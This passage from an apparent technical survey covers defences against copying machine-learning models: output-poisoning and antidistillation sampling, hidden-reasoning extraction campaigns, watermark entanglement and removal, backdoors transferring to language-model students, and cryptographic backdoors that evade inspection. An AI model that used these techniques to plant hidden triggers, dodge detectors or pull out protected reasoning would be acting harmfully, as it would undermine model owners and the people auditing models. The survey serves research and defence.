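Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the change from true to false answers very abrupt. With a threshold of 0.9, a clear photograph of a beagle with *c* = 0.98 gets the true answer, and a photograph of a cat with *c* = 0.55 gets the false one. Only a query very close to the threshold gets a noticeable mixture. For example, the model might rate a picture 89.9% beagle, 6.1% boxer and 4.0% poodle, while *f̂* rates it 2% beagle, 18% boxer and 80% poodle. Then *c* − *t* is −0.001, α is about 0.73, and the service returns 25.6% beagle, 14.8% boxer and 59.6% poodle.

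The defence lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40%, and that of the service for honest users by less than 0.5%. Stronger protection reduced the service's accuracy more. On photographs of 17 kinds of flower, one setting cut the copy's accuracy to 14.3%, but the service's own accuracy fell to 91.1%, from 98.2% without the defence. The extra errors affect customers with unusual pictures, who receive a deliberately false answer with no warning.

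Kariyappa and Qureshi consider two ways a copier might adapt. The copier could try to copy the whole service, including the defence. They reply that few queries would get true answers, so the copier would need many more queries, and the owner could ban anyone who sent so many odd pictures. Alternatively, the copier could keep only the confident answers, which are more likely to be true. They reply that the owner could make the false answers equally confident. They did not test either reply, and the first depends on recognizing one copier behind many accounts. They acknowledge, when discussing other defences, that detectors based on a user's history fail when several users collude.

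The defence also assumes that the copier has little data of the right kind. Unlabelled photographs of dogs are easy to find, and the service would label nearly all of them correctly.

### Misleading the copier's training

Prediction poisoning, a method from Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, also returns a weighted average of the true answer and a false one, but in the same proportions for every query. Someone copying the model uses each answer to compute a direction in which to move the copy's weights. The method looks for the false answer that turns this direction as far as possible from the one the true answer would give.

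Kariyappa and Qureshi, who designed the rival method adaptive misinformation, tested prediction poisoning and found that copies of the flower classifier had 63.6% accuracy when the service's own accuracy was about 91%. At the strongest settings, the service answered every query from honest users incorrectly, while copies of the flower and digit classifiers were still right about half the time. The altered probabilities remained correlated with the true ones, so a copy trained on thousands of them could recover some of the original's knowledge. They also report that prediction poisoning is orders of magnitude slower than adaptive misinformation because it needs several gradient computations for each query.

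Another approach alters the probabilities but leaves the top answer unchanged, so it doesn't affect honest users who only want a label. But a copier can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that a defence of this kind was only marginally better than none against that strategy.

"Nasty teacher" training builds a similar effect into the weights. The owner trains a network to give the correct top answer while making its output probabilities as different as possible from an ordinary network's. A student model that imitates these probabilities learns misleading relations between the classes. Since the top answers are still correct, a copier can again train on those alone. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) also builds its defence into the victim model's parameters, because it finds that defences applied to outputs tend to be slow and to reduce accuracy too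 much.

### Antidistillation sampling

Copying a language model usually means training on its text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that "distillation" originally meant matching a teacher model's probabilities, but now means something closer to using the teacher to produce synthetic training data. When a service returns only text, a defence that alters probabilities affects the copier only if it changes the words. The most valuable words are often in the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer.

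*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model picks each token of the trace. The method favors tokens that the model would plausibly have written anyway but that would harm a student model trained on them. Since the owner doesn't know what model the copier will train, the method uses a small proxy model in its place.

In principle, the owner could train the proxy for one step on each possible next token and see how much its loss on a set of test problems rises. That would take a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. Let θ_P be the proxy's weights and *g* the direction in which moving them raises the test loss fastest. They compute *g* once, and then score every possible token with

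Δ(token) = [log *p*(token; θ_P + ε*g*) − log *p*(token; θ_P)]/ε,

where ε is a very small number. The first term comes from a slightly damaged proxy and the second from the original. A token scores high if the damaged proxy finds it more likely than the original does, and training on such tokens moves a student towards the damage. For small steps, this score is proportional to the rise in loss that the separate training steps would have measured. It needs only two runs of the proxy for each token of text.

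The model then picks each token with probability proportional to

exp(log *p*(token; θ_T)/τ + λΔ(token)),

where θ_T is its own weights, τ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, and λ is the strength of the defence. Suppose τ is 1 and the model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, the probabilities become about 36% and 64%.

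Savani and colleagues defended a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the teacher, using a proxy from the Qwen family. The defence worked even against a student from the Llama family trained on the teacher's traces. At a setting where the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, students trained on its traces did worse than if they had never seen them. Raising the temperature instead had the same effect on students only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

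However, the defense also made the model much worse for honest users. On school mathematics problems, the teacher's accuracy was 82.0% at a mild setting and 70.8% at a stronger one, and the stronger setting could make the reasoning unreadable. In one sample, about a painter's monthly sales, the trace contains repetitions of the word "fiber" and then an apology for handling only XML-RPC requests, a kind of message between computers. A clear worked solution with the right answer, $1,200, follows the trace. A copier could discard the nonsense and train on the solution. Savani and colleagues report no test of a copier who filters the data this way.

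### Less conspicuous traces

Later methods are designed to make the damage harder to see. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) criticizes antidistillation sampling for the overhead of running a proxy during generation and for traces that switch languages in the middle of an English problem. On a sample problem, the paper's own method produced a cleaner trace.

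*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) criticizes antidistillation sampling on similar grounds, along with Defensive Output Generation, a 2025 method whose traces change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in different words. It uses research on "thought anchors", the few sentences in a trace that most influence the rest of the reasoning and the answer, to design a defence that takes detectability into account.

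Other methods rewrite the reasoning trace after the model has produced it, so the defence need not make the answer worse. PART, from *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), uses a small extra model to change a trace's wording and structure while keeping its information. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) takes the same general approach. But a trace that a person can follow contains the steps of the solution, and a copier could use an openly available model to rewrite those steps in a form that suits training.

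### Copying campaigns in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of copying its language model, Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

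Resellers gave the companies access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. This defeats a limit on queries per customer and weakens Kariyappa and Qureshi's proposal to ban people who send too many strange inputs.

The individual queries looked ordinary. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which any business might send. It was recognizable as copying only because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a later Anthropic disclosure, reports that some copiers sent Claude their own models' conversations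 with users, or silently passed their customers' requests on to Claude. Because these are real customers' questions, a detector of unusual inputs would not flag them. The same summary puts one campaign by Alibaba at 151 million exchanges.

Some customers also have permission to train on a model's answers. OpenAI, for example, has offered distillation as a service. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that it is particularly hard to stop copying without discouraging such legitimate uses.

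### Withholding the reasoning

Developers that hide their models' raw reasoning often return a summary instead, and people copying the models have tried to get the original. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

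In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data that copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. 许 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes the methods. Copiers had repeatedly edited the earlier part of a conversation to try to draw out the model's reasoning, so API accounts created after August 31 cannot make such edits with the newest models. Classifiers also block requests such as translating the earlier reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic charges for the blocked requests.

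The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that could still mean refusing up to 1,000 of every million requests from honest customers. Some developers also had to update their software. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away people who were copying its models.

OpenAI made similar changes, described in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

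These figures measure how much reasoning gets out, not how good the copies are. Anthropic measured the copies in one test, which 许 also reports. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points, but the copy still fixed most of the bugs.

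Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) show in *CoT-Proxy* that a copier can learn a lot from a model without seeing its hidden reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the reasoning summaries that its API returns. This raised Qwen3-4B's score from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, which tests agents on long tasks. In a separate experiment with an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, training on the teacher's actions alone raised Qwen3-4B's AppWorld score from 7% to 18%, and adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. An owner who wanted to keep this training data from copiers would have to withhold the summaries too, but could hardly withhold the actions, which customers are paying for.

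Protecting one company's model may also lead people to copy another company's instead. Anthropic gave this as a reason for the whole industry to adopt such defences. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that Chinese developers were looking to extract the abilities of GPT-6 Astra after its release in September.

### Secretly worse answers

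A copier whose requests are blocked knows to try something else, but one who gets subtly worse answers may not notice, and those answers might spoil the copy. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommended that companies alter their responses to suspected copiers in this way. Their joint advisory, on copying by Chinese companies, also warned that copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A copier could, for instance, include questions with known answers, or send the same question from several accounts and compare the results.

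Anthropic has announced a silent measure of this kind for a related purpose. Willison, a software blogger, quotes its statement that Claude Fable 5 would become less effective at some work related to developing competing models. The methods include changing the prompt and adding steering vectors, which are fixed adjustments to the model's activations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said that users would not see it happening, unlike its measures against distillation. Secrecy makes it harder for a copier to adapt, but a customer flagged by mistake would not know to complain. Owners who expect some copying to succeed can plant watermarks meant to survive it.

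None of these methods protects a model whose weights have leaked. Someone who steals a classifier defended by adaptive misinformation can run *f* without *f̂*, and someone who steals a language model can sample from its ordinary probabilities and read all its reasoning. A stolen nasty teacher still produces misleading probabilities, but its top answers are correct, so the thief has a working classifier and doesn't need to train a copy.

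## What watermarks show about entangling two behaviours

A watermarked network, like a locked one, has a second behaviour that most users never see. Its owner hopes that anyone who copies the first behaviour will also copy the second. Researchers have therefore measured how closely the two behaviours are connected and what happens when someone tries to separate them. An attacker who wants to open a lock faces a similar problem.

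### Why copying loses an ordinary watermark

Jia and colleagues built a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and should output 1 if their sum is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. As a watermark, it also outputs 1 whenever *x*₂ is −1, a value that no ordinary input has. The network computes

*y* = σ(R(*x*₁) + 2R(*x*₂) − R(*x*₂ + 2) + 2 − 1),

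where R(*z*) = max(0, *z*), and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. An output above 0.5 counts as 1.

On an ordinary input, *x*₂ and *x*₂ + 2 are both positive, so the sum inside σ simplifies to *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which gives the right rule. When *x*₂ is −1, R(*x*₂) is 0 and R(*x*₂ + 2) is 1, so the sum is *x*₁ and the output is above 0.5 for any positive *x*₁.

A copier who doesn't know about the watermark sends only ordinary inputs and trains a network of the same shape on the answers. The copy that Jia and colleagues give is

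*y* = σ(0.96R(*x*₁) + 1.08R(*x*₂) − 1).

On ordinary inputs this equals σ(0.96*x*₁ + 1.08*x*₂ − 1), which is almost the right rule. On the watermark, R(*x*₂) is 0 and the sum is 0.96*x*₁ − 1. Even when *x*₁ is 1, the result is σ(−0.04), or 0.49, so the copy always outputs the label 0 and the watermark no longer works. The table shows the calculation for three inputs.

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | Original | Copy |
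|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 (ordinary) | σ(0.40) = 0.60, so 1 | σ(0.42) = 0.60, so 1 |
| 0.3, 0.4 (ordinary) | σ(−0.30) = 0.43, so 0 | σ(−0.28) = 0.43, so 0 |
| 0.8, −1 (watermark) | σ(0.80) = 0.69, so 1 | σ(−0.23) = 0.44, so 0 |

The copy lost the watermark even though the copier did nothing to remove it. When *x*₂ is between −2 and 0, the original computes *x*₁ + |*x*₂| − 1, while the copy ignores *x*₂. The two networks agree closely on every input the copier would send, so the original's answers contained no evidence of this difference. The neuron behind the watermark, R(*x*₂ + 2), is also active on every ordinary input, so sharing a neuron with the task was not enough to preserve the watermark.

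Trained networks tend to share even less between the two behaviours, as the separate neurons in Jia and colleagues' digit classifier showed. Anyone with the weights and a marked image can see this separation, and some detectors don't even need a marked image. For each class, the detector Neural Cleanse measures how much pictures from other classes must change before the model assigns them to that class, and it flags the model if one class is unusually easy to reach. It gave a clothing classifier with an ordinary watermark a score of 8.84, and any score above 2 is suspicious.

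### Which hidden behaviours pass to a copy

Language models can lose hidden behaviours in the same way. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained two teacher models to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then trained student models on their outputs. The teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to everyday prompts refused 1.1% on average, hardly more than the 0.75% before training. Students trained to match the teachers' full probabilities for each next word on the same prompts refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%. The probabilities include words that the teacher could have written but did not, so they can carry traces of a behaviour that never appears in the text.

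Knowledge passed from teacher to student more easily than the backdoor did. Mansurov and colleagues also gave a teacher extra training on school science questions. A student with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 50% to 57% on new questions after training on this teacher's answers to unrelated prompts, and to 56% after training only on number sequences the teacher had written. A teacher without the extra training produced no such gain. Two students from another model family barely improved. The researchers attribute the easier transfer to such knowledge slightly changing the teacher's output on many inputs, whereas a backdoor changes it only when the trigger is present.

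A backdoor can still pass to a copy if the copier's own data contains part of the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes a trigger made of several common words that rarely occur together. Most of the transfer came from ordinary prompts that contained exactly one of the words. Mansurov and colleagues built a similar trigger from words such as "name" and "many", but almost nothing transferred through written answers, so using common words does not guarantee transfer.

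With image classifiers too, whether a copy inherits a watermark depends on which output it was trained to imitate. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) put one watermark in a classifier's scores and another in its internal features, which some services also sell. They found each watermark in every student model that had imitated the output containing it. In the other students, detection was no better than chance.

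### Making the task and the watermark share features

Jia and colleagues' remedy, entangled watermarking, is to train the network to represent marked images much as it represents ordinary ones. Someone who copies the features needed for the task should then copy the watermark too.

To measure how mixed two groups of examples are, they use the soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL). Write *x*ᵢ for the features of example *i* at some layer. For *N* examples, the loss is

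SNNL = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖²/*T*) / Σₖ exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ‖²/*T*) ],

where *j* runs over the other examples in the same group as *i*, and *k* runs over all the other examples in both groups. Each exponential is near 1 for two close examples and near 0 for two distant ones. The fraction is therefore the share of an example's total similarity that lies within its own group. If the groups form separate clusters, the share might be 99%, and the example adds 0.01 to the average. If the groups overlap completely, the share is about half and the example adds 0.69. The temperature *T* sets how much weight close neighbours get.

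The full objective, which training minimizes, is

L = L_CE − κ Σₗ SNNLₗ,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy, SNNLₗ is the soft nearest neighbour loss at layer *l*, and κ sets the strength of the entanglement. The minus sign rewards mixing, the opposite of what NTL does.

The training procedure has four steps:

1. The owner picks a source class and a target class, such as the digits 3 and 5. Marked images are 3s with a small white square, labelled as 5s.
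2. The program places the square where it affects the SNNL most. It can also adjust the marked images so that an unmarked model is less likely to call them 5s, which guards against false accusations, and so that they are easier to entangle.
3. The network trains on a few batches of ordinary images with κ set to zero, then on one batch that combines marked 3s with genuine 5s, with κ above zero. This cycle repeats until the loss settles.
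4. Along the way, the program adjusts each layer's temperature by gradient descent.

On the clothing classifier, the watermark did not survive copying when training used more than three ordinary batches per marked batch, and accuracy fell sharply when it used fewer than one. Training with the extra images takes 1.5 to 2 times as much computation.

### How well entangled watermarks survive

Jia and colleagues copied each model by having it label its own training data, then training a new network on those labels. The table gives the percentage of marked inputs that received the owner's chosen label, minus the percentage for an unmarked model. The last column gives how many percentage points less accurate the original was than a model with an ordinary watermark.

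| Task | Ordinary watermark, in copy | Entangled watermark, in original | Entangled watermark, in copy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 99.9 | 65.7 | 0.1 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 9.0 | 87.8 | 58.1 | 0.2 |
| Spoken commands | 3.6 | 96.5 | 41.7 | 0.6 |
| Clothing, with a ResNet | 5.7 | 94.2 | 24.6 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with a ResNet | 7.8 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, with a ResNet | 8.3 | 67.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

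With the entangled watermark, an average of 38.4% of marked inputs still worked in the copy, compared with 5.8% with the ordinary watermark. Even on CIFAR-10, where the share was lowest, an owner needed just under 100 queries to show with 95% confidence that a suspect model was a copy. Entangling lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 0.81 points.

The method works least well on ResNets, in which each block adds its input directly to its output. A marked 3 has almost nothing in common with a genuine 5, and these direct connections carry the difference forward through the network. Forcing the network to represent the two similarly can make it confuse ordinary 3s and 5s. For ResNets, the researchers therefore took marked images from a different dataset, such as digits for a clothing classifier. On CIFAR-10, the copy's figure is low partly because the original model learned the watermark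 poorly.

Jia and colleagues call this attacker "white-box", but the attacker only trains a copy on the original model's labels and never reads its weights. They did let attackers modify the finished copy, for example by deleting the neurons that ordinary images activate least, which removes many backdoors. This pushed the watermark's success rate below 20% only after the copy had lost more than 40 points of accuracy. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, gave the entangled clothing classifier a score of 1.24, well below its threshold for flagging a backdoor.

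Two other attacks did better. Entanglement had made the two behaviours harder to tell apart, but these attacks could still exploit the remaining difference. In the first, an attacker who knew the method and the trigger, but had to guess the two classes, trained the copy with a negative κ to push the groups apart. On the clothing classifier, the watermark fell from 48.8% to 22.8% after a wrong guess and to 6.3% after a right one. The second attack used two standard anomaly detectors to find unusual activations in the last hidden layer. They caught 93% and nearly 100% of marked images, but refusing everything they flagged would have lowered the copy's accuracy by 7 to 8.6 points.

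Later tests of the same method on CIFAR-10 disagree widely. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, found that 15% of marked images still worked in a copy trained on the model's probabilities, and 0.6% in a copy trained on its top labels alone. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, found that more than 99% did. (Their figure does not subtract the rate for unmarked models, which was 17.5%.)

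The copiers' choice of queries probably explains much of the gap. Mei and colleagues' first two copiers used the model's own training images, while Xiao and colleagues' copiers also sent unrelated photographs. When Mei and colleagues tried a copier that generates its own images, the entangled watermark survived at 87.4% and an ordinary one at 84.8%. In the two-number network, a copier that sent negative values of *x*₂ would also have found the watermark. So even without entanglement, a watermark can survive because the copier sends queries from outside the task.

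Mei and colleagues' own method, T2S, directly trains the watermark to survive copying. During training, it keeps a simulated stolen copy alongside the original. Each round updates the copy to imitate the original on ordinary images, then tests the copy on marked ones. T2S then calculates how changes to the original's weights would have affected the copy, and adjusts the original to strengthen the copy's watermark. A second loss term maintains ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 99.9% of marked images triggered the watermark in copies trained on the original's probabilities and 97.6% in copies trained on its labels alone, while the original lost about half a percentage point of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the rate for copies trained on labels alone was 68.7%.

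### A measure of entanglement

Xiao and colleagues defined entanglement as a number, so that researchers could compare watermarks of different designs. At each layer, they average the features of the marked data to get a vector *m*ₗ, and average those of ordinary data to get a vector *d*ₗ. The measure is the lowest similarity at any layer:

RE = minₗ |*m*ₗ · *d*ₗ| / (‖*m*ₗ‖ ‖*d*ₗ‖).

The measure is 1 if the two averages point the same way at every layer and 0 if they are at right angles at any layer. The minimum across layers matters because a copier may miss the watermark if even one layer keeps the two kinds of data apart.

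A theorem about linear models supports this choice. A linear copy can output only weighted sums of the answers in its training data. If the model's answers to marked inputs are at right angles to all its answers to the copier's queries, no weighted sum can reproduce them. Xiao and colleagues also argue that RE sets a lower limit on how strongly training on ordinary data affects the watermark. Their proof assumes that the contributions of different layers never cancel out, which may not hold in a trained network, so the experiments are better evidence.

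In the experiments, watermarks and backdoors with higher RE survived copying better, and backdoor-style marks survived much less well when RE was below 0.3. The type of trigger mattered little, and even a mark triggered by a simple sticker on the image carried over to the copy when RE was high enough.

However, RE is a coarse measure. Two groups can have similar averages and still form separate clusters, as tests with anomaly detectors showed for entangled watermarks. A watermark with a low RE can also survive copying. One version of Xiao and colleagues' own watermark had an RE of only 0.04, yet 68.7% of its marked images still worked in the copy.

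### Removing an entangled watermark

Xiao and colleagues then attacked the entangled watermarks with a method called WRK. The attacker has the weights of a stolen model and a small share of the training data, 5% for CIFAR-10, but doesn't know the trigger. The attack has two parts:

1. It distorts some ordinary images strongly, in directions that raise the model's loss, and gives them random labels.
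2. It resets the last layer and fine-tunes the whole model on the distorted images and on ordinary ones with correct labels. A penalty discourages the last layer from returning to its old weights.

The attack works because owners make these watermarks by slightly changing ordinary images and giving them different labels. The boundary between the two labels must therefore run between each image and its marked version. Training on distorted images with random labels disrupts the boundaries around ordinary images in general, so the attacker doesn't need to know which boundaries belong to the watermark.

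Xiao and colleagues report that WRK, a watermark removal method, cut the success of existing watermarks by at least 88.79%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of Jia and colleagues' watermark from 99.9% to 8.8%, below the rate for a model that never had the watermark, while accuracy fell by only half a point. Of eight earlier removal methods tried on the same watermark, the best reduced its success rate to 12.7%, while deleting rarely used neurons and then fine-tuning left it at nearly 100%.

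TransNTL, the attack on locks between kinds of data, also fine-tunes a model on distorted versions of permitted images. Both attacks remove a hidden behaviour by changing how the model treats inputs close to its ordinary data. Entanglement protected the watermark from attackers who tried to remove the neurons that carry it, but not from this approach.

### A whole class as a watermark

Xiao and colleagues' answer is a class-feature watermark, which they embed by training the model to put unrelated images of several kinds in one class. For CIFAR-10, they used 150 images from ten kinds of object that the model was not meant to recognize. The method uses no marked versions of ordinary images, so there is no boundary between an image and its marked version for WRK to disrupt.

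After the first round of training, a second round adds two terms to the loss. One raises the similarity between the average features of the watermark and those of ordinary data, as in RE. The other keeps the watermark images close together along the directions where copying tends to distort features. With both terms, 91.3% of the watermark images kept their label in a copy of the CIFAR-10 model, compared with 57.3% without them. The watermark lowered the original model's accuracy by 0.3 points.

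To check a suspect model, the owner counts the share of watermark images that the model puts in either the original class or one other class. WRK tends to move the images together into that other class, which the researchers say they can predict. They report a combined share of at least 70.15% in models that an attacker has copied and then treated with WRK, but their detailed results include one lower figure, 64.7% on CIFAR-20 (the CIFAR-100 pictures sorted into 20 broad classes). Counting only the original label gives between 56% and 73% across five datasets.

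Adding up two classes makes success easier to reach, but it does not explain the advantage over older watermarks. Counted the same way, older watermarks kept only 16% to 22% on CIFAR-10 after copying and WRK, and models with no watermark scored at most about 15% on any of the five datasets.

### What a lock needs instead

These experiments tested watermarks, so any conclusions about locks are inferences. Entanglement ties a behaviour to the task so that anyone who copies the task also copies the behaviour. A lock needs the opposite, because having the public behaviour should not help someone get the withheld one.

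Ordinary training already favours the lock's owner, because a copier who lacks the secret mostly fails to reproduce behaviour that their queries never trigger. An owner can also use this loss deliberately. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes models trained to suppress an ability, such as Korean or multiplication and division. Fine-tuning quickly restored the ability in those models. A new, randomly initialized network trained to imitate the suppressed model relearned the ability substantially more slowly. An owner could safely publish such a copy only as a model without the ability, because no key could restore what the copy never learned.

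Someone who holds a locked model's weights has all its features, including any that support the withheld ability. NTL pushes the features of permitted and forbidden data apart, which leaves a detectable gap between them. Pulling the features together would make the gap harder to detect. Xiao and colleagues ran the same two kinds of anomaly detector on their class-feature watermark, and the best score was 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

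However, training cannot entirely remove the separation between the two behaviours. If a network gives different answers to two inputs, their activations must differ at some layer, even if a pair that exposes the difference is hard to find, as in the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. Jia and colleagues found that entangled networks process both kinds of input alike in the early layers and separate them later. In a lock built this way, the early layers would compute useful features even for unauthorized inputs, and an attacker might only have to retrain the last few layers, as with Yan's digit classifier.

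Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something, somewhat supports the idea that preserved features help an attacker. Studies often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after unlearning, and treats a CKA near 1 as a sign that the forgetting is reversible. Persistently low values are associated with lasting damage. By this reasoning, a lock that leaves the features of forbidden inputs nearly unchanged would be easy to open.

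*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) instead compares the data a model should forget with the data it should keep. "Grokked" models have been trained long past the point of fitting their training data, until they suddenly generalize well. The CKA similarity between the two kinds of data was 0.129 in grokked models, compared with 0.459 in the same kind of model earlier in training, and removing the unwanted data did less harm to performance on the rest. Such separation would help an owner withhold one ability without damaging others, but it could also help an attacker remove the lock with as little damage.

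The benchmark by Hong and colleagues allows a rough comparison of locks trained with and without a loss term that pushes features apart. Of the five locks they attacked, only NTL has this term. After the TransNTL attack, NTL was less accurate on forbidden data than the other four, so it resisted that attack best. But CUTI-domain resisted fine-tuning on labelled forbidden data better than NTL did, and H-NTL and CUPI-domain better resisted attacks with unlabelled data. The locks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether separation itself slows an attacker.

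A direct test would vary only how separate the model's features are for authorized and unauthorized inputs. Researchers could train a set of image classifiers to answer correctly when a secret patch is present and at random when it is absent. They would add Jia and colleagues' SNNL term between the features of pictures with and without the patch, and vary its weight κ from strongly negative, which separates the features, to strongly positive, which mixes them. All the classifiers would need similar accuracy with the patch and similar accuracy without it, because a less thoroughly locked classifier would be easier to unlock regardless of its features.

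For each classifier, the researchers would measure CKA at every layer and test how often a detector could identify pictures with the patch from their activations. They would then count how many labelled pictures without the patch an attacker needs to restore normal accuracy, first by retraining only the last layer and then by retraining the whole network. Each attack should be tried at several learning rates, since some NTL models collapse under careless fine-tuning. Training a new network on the same pictures would show how much the locked weights helped the attacker.

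If shared features help the attacker, the number of pictures the attacker needs should fall as κ rises, while the detector gets worse. The owner would then have to choose between a lock that is easy to notice and one that is easy to open. If the number of pictures stays the same, the owner could hide the separation between the two behaviours without weakening the lock. Nobody appears to have published a test of how this number changes with κ.

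## Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Entangling a watermark with a network's main task makes the watermark harder to notice, but anomaly detectors still caught most of the marked images. For some kinds of network, cryptographers have built backdoors that are much better hidden. They proved that telling a backdoored model from a clean one, even by reading every weight, would require solving a problem that researchers believe no practical computer can solve. An owner might hope to hide a withheld ability in the same way.

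### What practical detectors look for

Attackers often plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of the training images and mislabeling them. The trained network tends to represent these poisoned images differently from genuine images with the same label. One kind of detector therefore checks whether the network's activations on the training images in a class form two clusters. Spectral detectors find the direction in which the activations vary most and flag the images far out along it. Both kinds need the training data, which someone who has only downloaded the model does not have.

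Other detectors try to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. Neural Cleanse searches for it among small changes to the picture. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that spread across the whole picture, such as a faint overlay or a slight warp. FeatureRE searches for the trigger among the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches both the picture and the features.

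Each of these detectors relies on a trace that existing attacks leave, and later attacks suppress it. Future detectors may still find a backdoor that current ones miss.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) set out to prove results that would cover every possible detector. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The bank will test the classifier on past applications and may examine all of its weights.

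Here, a backdoor is a pair of procedures. The first replaces the honest training procedure and produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ that gets the opposite label. If the two labels are 1 and −1, then *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*).

The definition of undetectability uses an inspector who receives either the backdoored classifier *h̃* or an honestly trained classifier *h* and must say whether it has a backdoor. Let *p̃* be the probability that the inspector says yes when given *h̃*, and *p* the probability when given *h*. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference between *p̃* and *p* is negligible for every efficient inspector. An inspector is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security. The difference is negligible if, for every constant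 *c*, it is smaller than 1/*n*ᶜ once *n* is large enough.

A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if inspectors with black-box access cannot distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, and *white-box undetectable* if even inspectors who have the complete model cannot do so. The strength of either guarantee therefore depends on what the honest model looks like.

A backdoor has a third property, *non-replicability*, if seeing many inputs alongside their altered versions does not help anyone without the key to produce a new altered input. Someone without the key may still be able to produce one, because even ordinary classifiers make mistakes on some slightly altered inputs, and anyone may be able to find these.

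An undetectable backdoor must also leave accuracy almost unchanged, since measuring accuracy is one way to inspect a model. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore almost never occur in ordinary data.

### A backdoor that opens to a signature

The first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer keeps a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but producing a valid signature on a new message requires the signing key, even for someone who has seen many signed messages.

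The backdoored network runs a circuit that checks signatures alongside the ordinary classifier. The circuit treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the network outputs the label that the message specifies. Otherwise, it outputs the classifier's label.

A user sending queries would have to forge a valid signature to notice any difference from the original classifier. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and almost all cryptography depends on them.

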